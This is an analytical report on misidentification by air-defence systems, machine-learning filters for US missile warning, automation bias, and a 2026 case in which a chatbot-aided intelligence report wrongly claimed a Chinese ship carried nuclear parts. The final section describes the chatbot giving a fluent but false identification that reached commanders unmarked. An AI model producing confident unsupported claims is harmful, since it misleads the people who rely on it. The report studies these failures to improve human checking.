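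The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles used worldwide, when covering Iraq's would have been enough. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have checked for a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. This check might not have helped, since a power failure could have stopped both replies.

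The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained the crew to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. This explanation is much less complete than the British one. Transponders break, and a safer system would not have depended on this one.

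Commanders then had crews put the launchers on standby to allow a second check before Patriot fired, but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile paths, or "ghost tracks". According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. Its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

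The official summary said that soldiers had violated launch procedures but did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the officer did not deserve the reprimand that an Army board recommended. He had spent a decade opposing reliance on automatic mode, so he was not neutral, but his account explains how the accident happened, which the official summary does not. The precaution that commanders took after the first accident helped cause the second, because it turned a routine order to get ready into an order to fire.

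### What the tests had shown

According to Ding, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct the problem or teach crews about it. IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

The ghost tracks were harder to foresee because they were emergent behaviour. Each radar could work normally alone, and the false tracks appeared only when several worked together. A test with several batteries might have revealed them, but only if the batteries were spaced the right way and an aircraft was in the right place.

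The 2003 war also provides something that nuclear warning lacks, which is enough real attacks to calculate recall and precision. According to the Defense Science Board, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and Patriot engaged all nine. It also fired at two friendly aircraft, if the shot at the ghost track counts as one. So for decisions to fire:

recall = 9/9 = 100 percent

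precision = 9/(9 + 2) ≈ 82 percent

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 flights. Even at that low rate, nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. To show in advance that the rate was below one in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without an error, more than coalition aircraft flew in the whole war.

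These figures count only the shots. Ding writes that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. An American F-16 pilot once mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it, though nobody was hurt. The precision of the classifications was therefore probably below 82 percent.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on the evening of 21 December, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Early on 22 December, the crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them. The first destroyed a jet after both aviators had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind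 another jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

A Navy investigation found many causes. The table draws on accounts of the investigation in Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, and in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The last column is partly inference.

| Factor | What happened | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identification equipment | IFF failed repeatedly, and the crew on duty did not know it was not working | The jets lacked the signal that would have marked them as friendly |
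| Data link | Link 16, which shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks | The ship could not count on the jets' own position reports |
| Radar | The ship reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had faults | The crew had less time and fewer other readings to compare |
| Expectation | The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed | Anything still flying towards the carrier looked hostile |
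| Workload | Drones and missiles arrived while jets were returning, and some messages went unanswered | Corrections did not reach the people who needed them |

The crew's expectation was probably decisive, because it shaped how they interpreted the missing signals. If they had known that friendly jets were still in the air, they would have had a reason to check two unidentified tracks near the carrier. The data link failed completely for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shots, so that outage cannot be the whole explanation.

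The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mainly blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up) on the cruiser. Investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

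Software contributed less directly on the Gettysburg than it had with Patriot, whose software gave its crew a wrong answer. Aegis, the system that combines a warship's sensors and weapons, failed to give the Gettysburg's crew information they needed. Navy officers told reporters that Aegis had a fault in how it worked with IFF, and that other ships had the same fault. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the accident. But neither the officers nor the Navy's public explanation blamed Aegis for labelling the jets as missiles.

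People were also slow to correct the mistake. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer leading the watch took almost five minutes to give the order to stop. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for the second jet.

### The airliner over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews expected retaliation. Bläsius and Siekmann see this as the case where a machine might have done better, by using signal size and flight plans.

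The Iranian aviation authority's explanation partly supports them. It reported that the crew had moved their mobile missile launcher and failed to realign it, so its radar gave directions about 105 degrees off. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to come from another direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, called the report incomplete and short of hard evidence, so the details are uncertain.

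If the radar was misaligned, checking the strength of the returned signal would still have worked, since an airliner usually reflects far more radar energy than a cruise missile. Flight plans would have been less useful, because a program searching in the wrong direction would not have found a scheduled flight and might have treated this as further evidence of an attack. The program would also have needed current departure times, since the flight was almost an hour late. A simpler program could have compared the radar's readings with the positions that airliners broadcast and warned the crew about the misalignment.

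The loss of the Tornado is a reason to doubt that a machine would have done better. Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, even though a Tornado is much larger. The outcome depended on which checks the engineers had built in, as it did in the false alarm of 1983.

An American case from 1988 is better evidence for Bläsius and Siekmann. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but several crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of people rejecting correct data from a machine. Ding's account makes that less clear. Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing elsewhere, so a crew member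 who looked up the old number would have got data on the wrong plane. If so, the error arose because the crew didn't know the number had been reassigned, rather than because they distrusted the computer.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists study both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

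People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving advice from the AI. This rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but the figures measure how often people followed advice, including correct advice.

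In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the others in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others, after adjustment for skill, AI background and other differences.

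The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice questions right, while the others got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Adjusting for this difference in skill did not remove the gap, so training may have helped, but the experiment cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

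Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is doubtful. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI gave advice in about 44 percent of them:

236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519 trials

The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of them, and therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a trial would count as having rejected the advice, so the true rejection rate is probably much lower.

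Experts can do far worse than the cadets when a mistake is hard to see. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 percent. Experience does not always protect people, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

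Very reliable machines can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Researchers at the Wharton business school also found in January 2026 that people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*.

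The cadets could compare a wing with a picture, while a radiologist often has no such simple check. The cadet experiment therefore contradicts Bläsius and Siekmann's claim that warning staff can only believe the machine in cases where people can quickly check for themselves, but the mammogram study supports the claim where they can't. In the harder rounds of the cadet experiment, the picture hid one of the three features, so nobody could verify the advice by eye. Kahn and her co-authors left those rounds out of their analysis of errors. A nuclear alert that rests on hundreds of features would be more like one of those rounds.

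### Training and long watches

After the 2003 accidents, the Army general Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at watching a system that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds. If operators have too little training to question the system, it is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls.

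Hawley also criticises the Army for drilling crews in fixed procedures when they needed practice with difficult cases in which the system was wrong. The Army later added such cases and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became highly skilled.

More human control also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how many would have got through under the rule.

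### What applies to nuclear alerts

Nuclear attacks are much rarer than Iraqi missiles were in 2003, so the share of nuclear alerts that are false should be far higher than Patriot's 18 percent.

Missing information is also a danger in both fields. The Patriot crew treated a missing IFF reply as a sign that an aircraft was hostile, and Gettysburg's crew did not know that their own equipment had failed. Missiles have no IFF, but a nuclear warning crew might misread a missing launch notice, as in Russia in 1995. They might also misread a radar that shows nothing because it has broken or an enemy is jamming it. Displays should show whether each sensor and link is working, so that the crew can tell "no object" from "no data". Engineers can test this fully in peacetime by switching sensors off without telling the crew.

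A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming at it may fire within a minute to save itself. The duty teams at NORAD instead report how confident they are that an alert is real, and other people decide what to do. That gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, although they may all be relying on the same data.

Crews may also develop a different kind of trust in nuclear warning systems than in Patriot. Patriot had hit real missiles, so its crews had reason to trust it. Every report of a nuclear attack so far has been false, which should make warning crews sceptical of alarms. But they have also seen the system correctly report no attack every day for decades, and may trust it too much when it shows nothing. The experiment with the cadets could not measure that kind of error, because participants never had to notice something the AI had missed.

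The largest difference between air defence and nuclear warning is how much crews can learn from experience. Air-defence crews see many engagements. The Houthis, for example, tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times in the 14 months before the Gettysburg accident. Investigators could recover wreckage, interview survivors and compare recordings with what had been in the air. The Army and Navy changed their software and training as a result. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Nuclear crews have real false alarms to study but no real attacks, so their training for an attack depends on scripts.

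## Machine learning in American missile warning, 2024 to 2026

Like Patriot crews, the people who watch for missile launches from space must pick out a few real threats from many harmless signals. Since 2022, the US Space Force, which runs the American warning satellites, has been paying for machine learning to do part of this sorting.

The same satellites warn of nuclear attack and of missiles in conventional wars. Schiess (2026), in *FY27 National Security Space Programs*, calls the Space Force's warning systems essential to the national system for assessing attacks and says they warned American troops of an Iranian strike on their base in Qatar in June 2025. Software that the Space Force buys for everyday use would therefore also process the first signs of a nuclear attack.

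### A filter for false tracks

*Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In 2022 Anita McCorvey, who leads the team that maintains the satellite system, won an internal competition with a proposal to use machine learning to filter out false tracks. The project has a budget of $5.4 million, and the defence company Northrop Grumman is developing the software.

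The two figures are hard to reconcile. If there were 1,200 false alarms for every real event, only about five of the 6,500 monthly events would be real, but in 2024 rockets carrying satellites alone took off more than 20 times a month. Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, reports that American sensors tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025. Perhaps the 1,200 false alarms include tracks that older software discards before anyone sees them.

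McCorvey's team tested the idea on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, real and false. The filter removed 80 percent of the false ones and, according to Sodders, discarded no real events. Northrop Grumman's product page, *Ground Systems*, gives a reduction of 70 percent. Either would be a large improvement, but an 80 percent cut still leaves 240 false alarms for each real event, so people would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

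The Space Force did not say how many of the tracks were real, and how well the test shows that the filter keeps real tracks depends on that number. If half were real, the 3/*p* rule gives 95 percent confidence that the filter loses fewer than one real track in about 17,000. If the test had the same mix as Sodders's ratio, it contained about 83 real tracks, and the rule gives the same confidence only that the filter loses fewer than about one real track in 28.

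It is also unclear what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders writes that the software will reduce the false events presented to operators. John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the system would present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. In Stengel's version, the operator can overrule the software but still has to look at every track. If the software instead hides rejected tracks, it saves operators more work, but they cannot correct a wrong rejection because they do not see the track.

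The Space Force could check the tracks the filter hides against launches it knows about from other sources. If the filter kept all of the roughly 300 space launches in a year, testers could be 95 percent confident that it hides fewer than 1 percent of similar launches. That would be good evidence about large rockets from known sites, but weak evidence about anything else.

The Space Force planned to accept the filter in early 2025 but has apparently not announced doing so. Machine learning has probably entered live warning by another route. On 23 September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE, new ground software that processes the satellites' data. SciTec (2025), the company that developed it, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says this makes the system far more sensitive. Space Operations Command, whose squadron uses the software, mentions speed, accuracy and automation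 in its own announcement, but not AI. SciTec has a commercial reason to use the term, but if its description is accurate, learned software already helps determine which faint signals become tracks.

That makes a filter more necessary. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and more sensitive processing should do the same.

### How a learned track classifier works

The classifier receives each track as a list of numbers called features. These can include the brightness of the source, how quickly it brightens or fades, its speed and direction, and how long it lasts. Altitude is harder to determine because a single infrared camera measures only the direction to the source, so the software needs a second satellite or an assumption about the missile's path. Sodders writes that the Space Force's filter uses dozens of features.

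In the simplest kind of classifier, each feature adds or subtracts points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every track starts at −6. It gains 5 points if the source climbs and accelerates, gains 4 if it burns for more than a minute, and loses 3 if it lies where clouds are reflecting sunlight. The software turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A source that climbs and burns for over a minute has a total of 3 and a score of 0.95. If it also lies among sunlit clouds, the total falls to 0 and the score to 0.5. A source that burns for a long time without moving has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. It might be a forest fire or a volcano. American warning satellites have detected both (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

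An engineer could have chosen those points by hand, but in a learned classifier a training procedure finds them. It starts with arbitrary values, scores a recorded track and compares the score with the track's label, which is 1 for a real missile and 0 for anything else. It then shifts each value slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times over all the tracks. More powerful classifiers combine the features in complicated ways, so brightness may matter a lot at one speed and not at all at another. These combinations make the classifiers more accurate but leave people unable to read the rules.

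With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, a program that labeled every track false would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Engineers therefore have to give real missiles extra weight in training and count missed missiles and false alarms separately. They also keep some tracks out of training for testing. If two satellites recorded the same launch, both recordings have to be used for training or both for testing, or the test will be too easy.

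The labels are a less obvious weakness. Analysts had to decide which of the old tracks were real, and if they dismissed a real but unusual launch as noise, software trained on that label learns to repeat their mistake. NORAD's staff mistook balloon tracks for anomalies and discarded them for years, and a classifier trained on those decisions would have discarded the Chinese balloon as well.

Finally, someone sets the threshold score below which the filter hides a track. A threshold of 0.01 will hide very few missiles but leave a lot of clutter. Raising it to 0.5 clears the clutter but hides more of the real missiles that look unusual.

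### What a score of 99 percent means

Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. If 1,000 tracks in a test each get a calibrated score of 99 percent, about 990 of them are missiles and about 10 are something else.

Now suppose that a new kind of event, such as a previously unrecorded reflection, occurs 40 times, and the classifier gives it a 99 percent chance of being a missile each time. There are now 1,040 tracks with that score, of which 990, or about 95 percent, are missiles. Someone who checks only the total will see a small decline. But the score is wrong for all 40 new tracks, and an officer looking at one of them cannot tell that from the score. The Soviet computer's "highest" reliability rating in 1983 was an error of this kind.

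Calibration also depends on the mix of real and false tracks. If engineers calibrated the scores on equal numbers of each, a track scored at 99 percent in live use, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, would have only about an 8 percent chance of being real. Engineers can correct for this if they know the live mix, but the mix could change quickly in a war.

Poor calibration on familiar data is fairly easy to fix. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that the confidence of one image classifier differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. A simple correction, fitted on images they had kept out of training, reduced the gap to about 1 point. But in 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested classifiers on increasingly blurred and distorted images, and found that those with good calibration on clean images became overconfident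 as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best in their tests, but the calibration of these averages also worsened with distortion.

The filter's labels separate real missiles from false tracks, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 99 percent means only that a track is 99 percent likely to be a real missile. The score does not indicate whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead or who its target is.

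### Detecting unfamiliar input

Engineers want the software to recognise unfamiliar input and pass it to a person. One method flags a track when the classifier's highest score is low, but this fails when the classifier gives a wrong answer a high score. Another measures how far the new track lies from the nearest training examples. A third trains several classifiers separately and checks whether they disagree, although they may all make the same error because they were trained on the same recordings.

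Developers can also train a second model to estimate how probable each input is and reject the improbable ones, but this can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

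OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compares many of these methods on photographs. In the 2023 version, researchers set each detector to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On the benchmark's largest set of images, most detectors also accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones. When the unfamiliar images were very different, the best methods accepted roughly one in five.

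Missile tracks are easier to check than the benchmark's photographs because a rocket has to gain speed in a way that fits its thrust and weight. Ordinary software can therefore reject a track that no rocket could fly. But the benchmark suggests that detectors are weakest on inputs that nearly fit a known class, and a false alarm that fools a warning system will usually be such an input.

A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar events would send about 325 of the 6,500 monthly events to a person, or 11 a day. Crews could easily handle that in peacetime, but they probably could not keep up during a barrage, when many tracks look strange at once.

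### The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation

The software described so far sorts tracks from one kind of sensor. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose something much broader. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is meant to combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of threats in space and from missiles, and to attribute events to particular countries or groups. The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear launch decisions, so it is unclear whether the engine's output would ever reach the people who assess nuclear alerts, although the Space Force's missile sensors serve both purposes.

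DIU lists some demands as requirements and others as features that would distinguish a good proposal. The demands differ a lot in how much they help someone check the result.

| Demand | Status | Effect on human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from | Required | Operators can see which sensors support an alert |
| Documentation of models, training data and test data | Required | Government testers can look for gaps in advance |
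| Storage of several years of data | Required | Investigators can replay an error afterwards |
| Results on screen within five seconds, ideally two | Required | More time to check, but less data behind the first result |
| Alerts that can feed automated workflows | Required | Another machine may act before anyone has looked |
| Validation on representative test cases | Preferred | Buyers can compare the software with known answers |
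| Automated retraining | Preferred | The software may change after operators have learned its habits |

The five-second limit is probably harmless by itself. It applies to the software, from the arrival of data to the display, and sets no deadline for the person reading the display. Five seconds is about 3 percent of the roughly three minutes that NORAD's duty teams have to state their confidence in an alert.

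DIU also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", which makes its output harder to check. Nobody can confirm such a pattern by looking at the data, so an operator would have to rely on the software's explanation. DIU requires "transparent reasoning", but software can produce an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 for methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier supposedly used. When they replaced the classifier's learned values with random ones, some of the methods still highlighted almost the same parts.

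The volume of data would also be a problem. DIU expects 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal operation and up to 5 gigabytes a minute in bursts, about 200 times as much. An attack would probably cause such a burst, so people would have more output to check than usual and less time to check it.

DIU also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. It presumably wants the software to stay accurate, but poor data usually justify less confidence, and a company could meet the demand as written with software that reports too much confidence. Testers should check calibration separately on degraded data.

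Combining sensor data with intelligence reports can lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the sensors alone put the odds of a launch at 1 to 1, and a report of enemy preparations multiplies those odds by four. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If an officer sees "80 percent" and adjusts for the same report again, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The provenance requirement is the best protection against this, provided the display shows the officer what went into the score. Such a display would also show whether radar and satellites had each detected the object, or whether data from one had only raised the software's confidence in a detection by the other.

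The phrase "automated workflows" could cover anything from software that turns a radar towards a new object without human approval, where an error does little harm, to software that assigns interceptors or raises the readiness of forces, where an error could do a great deal. DIU lets the buyer choose between an analyst who works through each alert, a human who supervises and can intervene, and full automation, but does not say which tasks each option is for.

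Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond, and DIU has apparently not announced a winner. It expects candidates to demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment, so the first results will be weak evidence of performance on real warning data. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order the production version without another competition. The government's documentation and testing during the prototype stage are therefore the most important safeguard.

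### What machine learning could improve

Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, gives the usual reason for buying such software, which is that large numbers of drones and missiles overwhelm human operators. The Space Force's figures support this. If 6,500 events a month arrived evenly, crews would have to assess one about every seven minutes, day and night. An 80 percent cut would leave roughly one every half hour. A crew with fewer distractions can examine each event more closely, and McCorvey wants operators to make only the final decision.

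Crews learn to recognize odd signals by dismissing them, as American officers probably did in 1979 and 1980, and they lose this practice when software rejects the signals first. The Space Force could reduce the loss by giving crews some of the rejected tracks as exercises.

Machine learning could also help identify faulty sensors. A model trained on a sensor's normal output can detect that part of a camera has stopped responding, or that one satellite has started recording more heat than its neighbours over the same area. This may be the safest use in the field, because it needs no recordings of a nuclear attack, engineers can test it fully by deliberately corrupting the data, and a wrong result usually leads to an unnecessary inspection. It would also address a real weakness, since the Patriot crew in 2003 and the crew of USS Gettysburg in 2024 both relied on identification equipment without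 knowing it had failed.

The time saving is real but harder to credit to machine learning. In April 2024, Iran fired more than 150 missiles at Israel within hours, and in October it fired nearly 200. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that a Space Force crew cut its processing time by more than 38 percent for the second attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* attributes the improvement to shorter reports, software updates and new training based on the April data. Officers described "data" as a choke point and removed some of the delays. None of them mentioned machine learning, so at least part of the gain was possible without it.

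The two attacks are still the best argument for learning from experience. The crews faced a real barrage, studied the recordings and did better six months later. David Parnas thought military software needed this cycle of use and repair, which now works for conventional missile attacks.

### What the recordings lack

Grim, in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, reports that American crews recorded thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in the two years to July 2025. A learned classifier should therefore have plenty of real examples of short- and medium-range missiles, which no Cold War warning software had.

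A nuclear attack would differ from these recordings in ways that affect classification. Most of the recorded missiles burned for less time than intercontinental missiles do. Intercontinental missiles are launched mainly in tests, usually one at a time and from known sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025) adds that China or Russia could fire far more missiles at once than Iran did, so tracks would cross and merge more often.

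The recordings contain hardly any examples of some weapons. Whiting describes Chinese work on hypersonic gliders and on a weapon that enters orbit and can approach from any direction, avoiding the American warning radars. A classifier that has learned the arc of a ballistic missile may misjudge both once their engines stop. Stengel said that Northrop would add new weapons to the training data as countries develop them, but this works only for weapons that someone has already observed.

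The recordings also do not show how the system behaves under attack. Iran did not blind American warning satellites, but Whiting lists lasers, jammers and anti-satellite missiles that China could use to do so. Engineers can imitate the loss of a satellite by deleting data, but they cannot be sure how a damaged one would behave.

The Space Force retired the last of its 1970s-design warning satellites in September 2026, and new satellites will replace SBIRS. A new camera records the same rocket at a different brightness and level of detail, so engineers will have to convert the old recordings or wait for new ones.

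Simulated launches can fill some of these gaps, and DIU prefers companies that can generate them. But simulated data often have slightly less noise than real data. If all the real examples in the training set are false tracks and all the missiles of some type are simulated, the classifier may learn to treat low noise as a sign of a missile. It would then score very well in tests on the same simulation and poorly on a real launch with ordinary noise.

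An enemy also has some control over what goes into the recordings. Russia and China know that American satellites watch their missile tests. They can test a weapon one way and use it another, and keep their best decoys hidden until a war. Decoys work because there is almost no air in space to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so an empty balloon and a warhead can follow the same path. The defender has to look for small differences in temperature or spin, but an attacker can disguise these differences and can also make the warhead resemble a decoy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a separate notice in which DIU seeks sensors that can tell warheads from decoys.

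Decoys matter less for alert assessment than for missile defence, because the satellites detect the rocket before it releases them, and a rocket full of decoys is still an attack. Decoys mainly distort the estimate of the attack's size. A more serious deception for a warning system would be a false signal that imitates a launch, or a flood of harmless signals that leads operators to raise the threshold. Such a flood is a particular danger for a filter that hides tracks, because an enemy who learned what the filter discards could try to make a real missile resemble it.

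### Russia and China

Most of this evidence is American because the United States advertises its contracts and its officers testify in public. Even so, the officers give few details about AI in nuclear warning. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, spoke of modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI, without explaining how the two would be combined.

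Much less is public about other countries. Russia has been launching a new generation of warning satellites since 2015, and President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a warning system. Neither country has published anything comparable to the DIU solicitation, so outsiders cannot tell whether either uses machine learning to classify what its sensors track.

China's choices may matter most, because its policy and equipment are both changing. In a statement to Congress, Gebara (2026) describes a Chinese shift towards launch on warning and says China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. Launch on warning would leave less time to discover a classifier's mistake. The United States launched the first of its recently retired type of infrared warning satellite in 1970, and China has had infrared warning satellites for a much shorter time. Chinese engineers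 therefore probably have fewer recorded launches to learn from, and would have to rely more on simulation if they use machine learning.

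## Language models judging nuclear threats

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. With a chatbot's help, an analyst had produced an intelligence report that wrongly stated the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

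The large language models behind chatbots produce text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from patterns in an enormous amount of writing. They can therefore answer almost any question, including what an entry in a cargo list means, but this method does not guarantee that a fluent answer is true.

### Who could have caught the error

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account in detail. The analyst worked at Special Operations Command and had information about the ship's cargo from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined public sources with intercepted communications from classified databases and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

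Four people described the preparations to CNN. Two said armed troops were getting ready to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The table traces the report from the first data to the check that stopped the operation. The last column is partly inference, because the published accounts describe only the final check.

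| Stage | Who could have checked | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The Pacific branch supplies cargo information | Its staff in Hawaii | Explain the entry, if anyone had asked |
| The chatbot identifies the material | The analyst | Compare the answer with the cargo list, or ask a specialist in nuclear materials |
| AI formats the report | The analyst and any reviewer | Mark which statements came from a chatbot and attach the sources |
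| The report circulates | Every office that received it | Ask what the identification rested on |
| Forces prepare to board | The commanders planning the operation | Ask the same thing before aircraft took off |
| Shortly before the boarding | Officials who looked again | They found the error |

Accounts differ on who made the last check. ynet and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The Post may have confused whoever made the check with the analyst who wrote the report.

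The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and this one looked like any other. Participants in the experiments on automation bias knew when advice supposedly came from a machine, but the officers who received this report apparently did not know until somebody investigated.

All of this rests on unnamed sources. The other outlets repeat CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the mistake was. Mistaking an ordinary machine part for a similar one used to enrich uranium would be easier to forgive than inventing a cargo. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

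One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, when it accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but neither side opened fire. This kind of error can happen without AI, though AI probably makes it easier for one person to produce a convincing report without a specialist seeing it.

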